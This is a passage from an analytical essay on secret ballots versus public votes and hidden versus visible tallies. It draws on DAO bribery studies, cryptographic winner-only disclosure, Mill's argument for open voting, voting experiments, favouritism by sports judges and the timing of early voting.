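| Voter's share of the voting weight | How much more likely payment can be if she obeys | Bribe needed, compared with public votes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.5 percentage points | 67 times as much |
| 1% | 14 points | 7.2 times |
| 10% | 78 points | 1.3 times |
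| 20% | 95 points | 1.05 times |

The noise hides a vote that carries 0.1 per cent of the weight, but usually not one that carries 20 per cent, so a briber can concentrate on large holders. In one proposal with 556 voters, the briber's best plan was to bribe only 16 of them even when every vote was public, and fewer when the result revealed less.

Breckenridge and colleagues estimated the gain from hiding more of the result in 3,582 proposals from 30 DAOs. They could not observe how much people cared about each proposal, so they simulated this from the recorded votes. They assumed a briber who wanted a 90 per cent chance of success.

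| Proposals | Bribe needed with a noisy total | Bribe needed if only the winner is public |
|---|---|---|
| All 3,582 | 1.5 times as much | 2.9 times |
| The 649 where at least five voters would have to switch to change the result | 4.1 times | 14.2 times |

A later version of *B-Privacy*, by Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, reports an average gain of 3.5 times from noise, based on 2,503 proposals in 27 DAOs. They left out proposals where one person held more than half the voting weight, because hiding the count makes no difference there. They also let the briber divide his money differently, so excluding those proposals may not explain the whole increase from 1.5 to 3.5.

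Both versions describe the gain from noise as an improvement on exact totals, but they calculate it relative to publishing every vote. Exact totals already hide some votes, so adding noise to them must improve B-privacy by less than reported.

The weak protection for large holders matters less for herding than for bribery, because DAO members who follow influential people to protect their reputations probably tend to have smaller holdings, and noise hides small votes well. But large holders may also feel pressure from one another, and noise would do little to protect them.

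### Publishing only the winner

A DAO can go further and publish only which option won, but whoever counts the votes may still see the totals. *Enforcing Winner-Only Disclosure* (Li and Li, 2026) describes a way to find the winner without anyone seeing the totals. Each voter encrypts either her full voting weight or zero and proves that the encrypted value is one of the two. A group of trustees adds up the encrypted votes, compares the encrypted sum with the number needed to win, and decrypts only the result of that comparison. Anyone can check that the trustees counted exactly the votes the DAO had accepted.

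Li and Li tested the system with five trustees. Four of them together cannot learn the total, and even all five cannot get a false result accepted. The whole process took 28.5 minutes for 1,024 voters. Preparing the ballot proofs took most of that time, and the encrypted count took under three minutes.

Unless all five trustees collude, this system provides both ballot secrecy and tally secrecy. Late voters have no running tally to follow, and the result does not include the totals an influential member would need to work out how others voted. But all five trustees must take part in decryption, so one lost key could leave the DAO without a result, as happened to the cryptologists' association in 2025.

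## What is lost when ballots or the count are hidden?

If a DAO keeps ballots secret and publishes only the winning option, a token holder who has delegated her voting power can't find out how her delegate used it. He may have promised to oppose a proposal and then sold his vote to its supporters. Keeping the tally secret during voting has different drawbacks, because late voters can't learn from earlier ones or unite behind a compromise. A group can accept one set of drawbacks without the other. Shielded voting, for example, hides the tally during voting but lets the token holder check her delegate's vote afterwards.

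### Mill's case for voting in public

John Stuart Mill thought that ordinary voters, like delegates, should have to answer for their votes. He starts, in *Considerations on Representative Government*, from the fact that a vote gives power over other people, who will have to live under the government it helps to choose. He argues that nobody can have a moral right to power over others, so a voter holds this power in trust and must use it for the public good. A voter's personal wishes should not decide his vote, just as a juror's should not decide a verdict. Mill concludes that the public is entitled to know how each voter used this power.

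Mill also worried that a voter who never has to explain his vote may conclude that it is his own property, and he asked on what grounds we could then blame that voter for selling it. He expected people to vote out of greed, spite or class interest more readily in secret. He thought publicity would do good even if the public had poor judgement, because someone who expects to defend an unpopular vote will first make sure of his reasons.

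John Stuart Mill would have opposed the secret ballot even if everyone could vote, since a majority can also vote selfishly. When only men could vote, he asked whether a man's wife and daughters were not entitled to know if he supported a candidate who would let married women own property.

Mill accepted secret voting in some cases. Members of a club may vote in secret because they are free to choose their company as they please. And if a powerful few can coerce a large share of the voters, the secret ballot may be "the smaller evil". His case against it in England therefore depended on the factual claim that landlords and employers had lost so much power that voters' own selfishness was now the greater danger. As evidence he pointed to the spread of bribery, since landlords who could command votes would not need to buy them.

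Supporters of the ballot disputed the facts. George Grote, a historian and MP, had complained in 1831 that nearly every elector saw his vote only as a commodity. In 1851 Richard Cobden, another radical politician, wanted to protect everybody "from the influence of everybody else". History Today, which cites both men, also describes some particularly flagrant corruption in the general election of 1868, several years after Mill's book came out. Bribery may have shown that voters were escaping their landlords' control, but open voting made bribery easier.

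After 1872, miners in England, nationalists in Ireland and crofters (small tenant farmers) in Scotland could for the first time elect MPs to represent their own interests. This suggests that coercion had still mattered until then, although Parliament also gave many more men the vote in these years.

Open voting sometimes gave people without a vote the influence Mill hoped for. In 1828, Ireland's disenfranchised Catholic majority got Daniel O'Connell elected. But the same publicity helped landlords, because an open vote makes a voter answer to anyone who can reward or punish him, whether or not they care about the public good.

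Lever (2007), in *Mill and the Secret Ballot*, rejects the idea that voters are trustees. People normally act as trustees for those who can't act for themselves, but under universal suffrage a voter's fellow citizens have votes of their own. A single voter also has very little power, since she can only accept or reject a candidate, and even that depends on how thousands of others vote. Legislators make binding decisions for everyone else, so Lever thinks they should vote in public and citizens generally should not have to.

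She also denies that a right to vote would include a right to sell one's vote. People have a right to free speech, but we can still condemn them for using it to deceive others. In the same way, we can condemn a selfish vote without requiring everyone to reveal how they voted.

### Do people vote less selfishly in public?

Morton and Ou, in *Public Voting and Prosocial Behavior*, tested Mill's prediction in conditions that suited his argument, since nobody could threaten or bribe anyone. As in their bandwagon experiment, students could pay $2 to vote, either in secret or in front of the whole room, and a ballot drawn at random settled the result. Each group had six supporters of party A and four of party B. (The public votes in one type of election have exactly the same figures as in the earlier experiment, so the two papers probably share some sessions.)

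In two new types of election, a victory for B cost each of A's supporters a little but helped B's supporters much more.

| Election | Winner | Each of A's six supporters gets | Each of B's four supporters gets | Whole group gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | A | $25 | $5 | $170 |
| Equal | B | $20 | $20 | $200 |
| Unequal | A | $25 | $5 | $170 |
| Unequal | B | $18 | $23 | $200 |

In the equal election, A's supporters voted for B 6 per cent of the time, whether in public or in secret. In the unequal election, they did so 38 per cent of the time in public and about 12 per cent in secret. B's chance of winning rose from 47 to 74 per cent.

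Part of the 27-percentage-point increase came from B's supporters, who were voting for their own benefit, not out of generosity. They abstained 42 per cent of the time in secret but only 3 per cent in public. Since each ballot had an equal chance of deciding the result, we can estimate that their extra votes account for roughly 6 to 10 of the 27 points, depending on which change we count first.

Morton and Ou found less generosity in the equal election than in the unequal one. They had expected more, because in the equal election nobody would end up worse off than the people they had helped. The unequal election always came last in these sessions, after 16 others, so the order may have affected the result. They ran further sessions with different sequences and report that their main results held.

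The evidence is thin for so large an effect. Only 20 students voted in public in the main sessions, and 12 of them supported A. Each voted many times, but the precautions that kept the ballots secret also prevented the researchers from linking each student's choices. Their statistical tests therefore treat repeated choices by one person as if they came from different people. When 60 other students tried both methods in the equal election, A's supporters voted for B 8 per cent of the time in public and 4 per cent in secret, a much smaller difference.

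Those 60 students then chose, by secret ballot, which method to use in later rounds. Public voting was chosen by 56 per cent of B's supporters and 33 per cent of A's supporters, who stood to lose money if public voting helped B. Some of A's supporters may have chosen it because A had happened to win more often under public voting. But in groups where A had won equally often under both methods, about 42 per cent of A's supporters still chose public voting.

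Voting in public can make people more generous when they all know which result is best for the group. Voters in real elections often disagree about which result is best. A man whose neighbours all want to keep newcomers out of the district would feel pressure to vote as they do, even if he thought it selfish. Public voting may also keep some people away from the polls. Morton and Ou describe a field experiment by Gerber and colleagues (2013), in which easing people's worries about privacy raised turnout among those with no record of voting.

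### Judges who favour their compatriots

Sports judges tend to give higher marks to athletes from their own countries, and publishing marks under each judge's name lets anyone check for this. But it can also help judges collude. If two figure-skating judges agree to favour each other's skaters, each can see from the published marks whether the other kept the agreement. Anonymous marks make such deals harder to enforce, as the secret ballot did with vote buying, but they also hide national favouritism from outsiders.

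Figure-skating officials kept judges' marks anonymous for a time. In 2016 they decided to publish judges' scores again, according to the sports website The Comeback, a change that let outsiders analyse national bias. The reversal does not show whether anonymity or publicity caused worse problems. Publishing scores also achieves little unless someone acts on them. Ski-jumping judges who favoured their compatriots were less likely to be chosen for the Olympics, but figure-skating judges who did so were more likely to be chosen.

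Organizers can also reduce favouritism while keeping the judges' names public. In *Trimming of extreme votes and favoritism*, Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski (2026) studied freeski halfpipe, in which skiers perform tricks along a channel of snow. Until a rule change in the 2018/19 season, a skier's score was the average of five judges' marks. Afterwards, six or seven judges gave marks, and the highest and lowest were dropped.

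Suppose five of six judges give a ski run 80, 81, 82, 83 and 84, and the sixth, who is from the skier's country, thinks it deserves 82. If she gives it 90 instead, a plain average rises from 82 to 83.3. If the highest and lowest marks don't count, the average rises only from 82 to 82.5. She still has some reason to exaggerate, because her 90 is dropped instead of the 84. But the results sheet shows her 90 crossed out, which could embarrass her.

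Krumer and colleagues analysed 29,383 marks.

| | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Extra points from a compatriot judge, men | 0.43 | −0.10 |
| Extra points from a compatriot judge, women | 0.58 | 0.21 |

Favouritism was statistically significant before the sport began trimming extreme marks, but not afterwards in most comparisons. Trimming may not be the only reason, because the sport enlarged its panels at the same time and soon introduced an automatic alert for marks far from the others. However, the spread of marks for the same run did not shrink after the alert was introduced. Trimming requires numerical scores, so it cannot be used when a panel votes yes or no.

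### What late voters can learn

When the count is hidden, people may make a trip to the polls that a visible lead would have spared them, and supporters of two similar candidates can't see which one to unite behind. In Hummel and Knight's model, simultaneous voting also gives an undeserved advantage to whoever was ahead before voting began, because people have no results from elsewhere to correct their initial opinions and so rely on them too much. Hummel and Knight still prefer simultaneous elections when the front-runner starts only slightly ahead, since voting in turn gives early states too much weight.

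A visible count may be more useful when people have to find a few good items in a long list. Celis, Krafft and Kobe (2016), in *Sequential Voting Promotes Collective Discovery in Social Recommendation Systems*, studied this with 1,211 online workers and two short courses, one on programming and one on styles of painting. For each course, the experiment had three stages:

1. Ten people answered questions and explained their answers.
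2. Four groups of 25 voted for the explanations they thought were good. Three groups could see the votes so far, and one could not.
3. New participants read each group's two most popular explanations for every question, without the original lesson, and took a test. Others read explanations that the researchers had picked as the best, or that had been picked at random.

At the end, participants rated their skill before and after the course on a scale from 0 to 4. Those who had read explanations chosen by groups with visible votes reported significantly more improvement than those who had read explanations chosen by groups with hidden votes. Their test scores were also higher on average, but chance could explain that difference. University teachers who graded the explanations saw no clear difference between the two sets, and gave slightly higher marks to the set from hidden votes.

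Celis and colleagues think their study had too few participants to detect a difference in test scores. They also think the feeling of having learned something is valuable in itself, because it motivates people to continue. But people can be wrong about how much they have learned. The correlation between participants' ratings of their own skills after the course and their test scores was only 0.31.

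Another weakness is that Celis and colleagues had only one group with hidden votes for each course, although their statistics allowed for differences between groups. The group's readers, about 100 per course, all read the same explanations, picked by the same 25 voters. If those voters happened to choose badly, adding more readers would not reveal it.

The group that could see the count also saw the most popular explanations at the top of the list, while the other group saw them in random order. The benefit may have come from spending less time on poor explanations or from choosing a better pair. If two popular explanations make the same point, voters who can see the count may support a third that adds something new, while voters who cannot see it may pick both of the first two. Celis and colleagues could not tell which mechanism was responsible. In the painting course, votes were more concentrated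 on a few explanations when the count was visible, as herding would predict, but in the programming course the difference was not significant.

The conditions favoured a visible count because people could vote for as many explanations as they liked, most of the list was not worth reading closely, and a bad choice did little harm. In the programming course, which had few good explanations, groups chose similar ones whether or not they could see the votes. Voters have even less to discover in an election between two well-known candidates.

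### Should everyone vote with the same information?

Even if late voters make good use of the count, it may be unfair to give them information that early voters didn't have. Thompson (2004), in *Election Time*, treats simultaneous voting as a democratic principle, and in *Electoral Spontaneity* (2008) he bases it on equal respect. If citizens know only what they would have known if they had all voted at once, no one's choice is worth more than anyone else's. Suppose two people support the same minor candidate. The one who votes early wastes her vote on him, while the one who votes late sees that he has no chance and helps decide between the leaders. Thompson also values the shared experience of going to the polls on one day. He would limit exit polls and early projections, and he doubts that postal and early voting should be expanded.

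One objection is that voters already have unequal information. By the mid-2010s, between a quarter and a third of American votes came in before election day. Many people had already voted when FBI director James Comey announced, on 28 October 2016, the discovery of more emails connected with the investigation of Hillary Clinton. The economist McCrary compared changes since 2012 in counties where early voting had begun before the announcement with changes in counties where it had not. She estimated that exposure to the news reduced the Democratic share of the vote by 2 percentage points. Some early voters would presumably have chosen differently if they had waited.

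However, the earliest voters tend to be older and more partisan, so late news may matter less to them. Requiring everyone to vote on the same day might also make access to voting less equal, even if it made voters' information more equal. Herron (2021) told Congress that turnout tends to be lower in states where voting takes more effort, and that minority voters have made heavy use of early voting. In Florida, for example, Black voters have been especially likely to vote on the Sundays before election day, in a tradition known as "Souls to the Polls".

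Early voting can preserve tally secrecy if officials leave the early votes uncounted until the polls close. Someone who votes on the last day may have read more news than an early voter, but she knows no more about how others have voted. Thompson's principle therefore combines two demands. Voting on one day gives people more equal access to news about the candidates, while hiding the count prevents some of them from knowing how others voted.

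A stronger objection to hiding the count is that opinion polls can already show who is winning. If ten polls put one candidate 20 points ahead, late voters know who is winning whether or not officials publish a tally. But polls published before voting starts are available to everyone, while the first voter has no running tally to see. Polls are also too imprecise to show who is ahead by a few hundred votes in a close race, so hiding the count still withholds information that could change people's behaviour.

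### Four kinds of vote

How much these losses matter depends on what the vote is for.

| Setting | Main loss if individual votes stay secret | Main loss if the count is hidden during voting | What weighs most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political elections | Nobody can shame a selfish voter | Supporters of similar candidates can't unite during the vote | Protecting voters from pressure and giving them equal influence |
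| Legislatures | Constituents can't judge their representatives | Members can't adjust to one another during the vote | Accountability |
| Expert panels | Outsiders can't detect bias | A vote can't alert later members to a decisive objection | Independent judgement and shared reasons |
| Scheduling polls | The organizer doesn't know who can't come | People can't see which times are worth rearranging their plans for | Coordination |

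In a legislature, constituents can use the voting record to check on their representative, but so can party leaders and bribers. Some legislatures therefore use secret ballots for certain decisions. According to Morton and Ou, the Italian parliament used them extensively until 1988, the European Parliament allows them if a fifth of its members ask, and the US Congress often uses them for committee assignments. A legislature loses little by hiding the count, since members can negotiate before they vote. Hiding it may even improve accountability. When the count is visible, a member who sees that an unpopular bill will pass without her can vote against it to please her constituents, even if she would have supported it had her vote been needed.

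Experts need protection too, especially if they must keep working together. Yet nine of the top eleven American law schools do not use secret ballots for staff decisions, according to Morton and Ou. Panel members can still learn from one another when the count is hidden, as long as they discuss the evidence first. Speaking order then affects herding less than when members hear only votes. In the model of *Optimizing Voting Order on Sequential Juries*, the ablest juror should go first if each juror reveals her evidence along with her vote.

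Scheduling polls benefit most from visible answers. Suppose ten colleagues can all meet at noon on Tuesday, and the eleventh has a dental appointment then that she could easily move. She will probably move it if she can see their answers. Otherwise she will mark herself as unavailable, and the group may settle for a time that suits fewer people. The Doodle polls suggest that when answers are visible, some people also tick times they don't really want in order to look cooperative. An organizer could avoid most of this by showing participants only the totals and keeping the names to herself.
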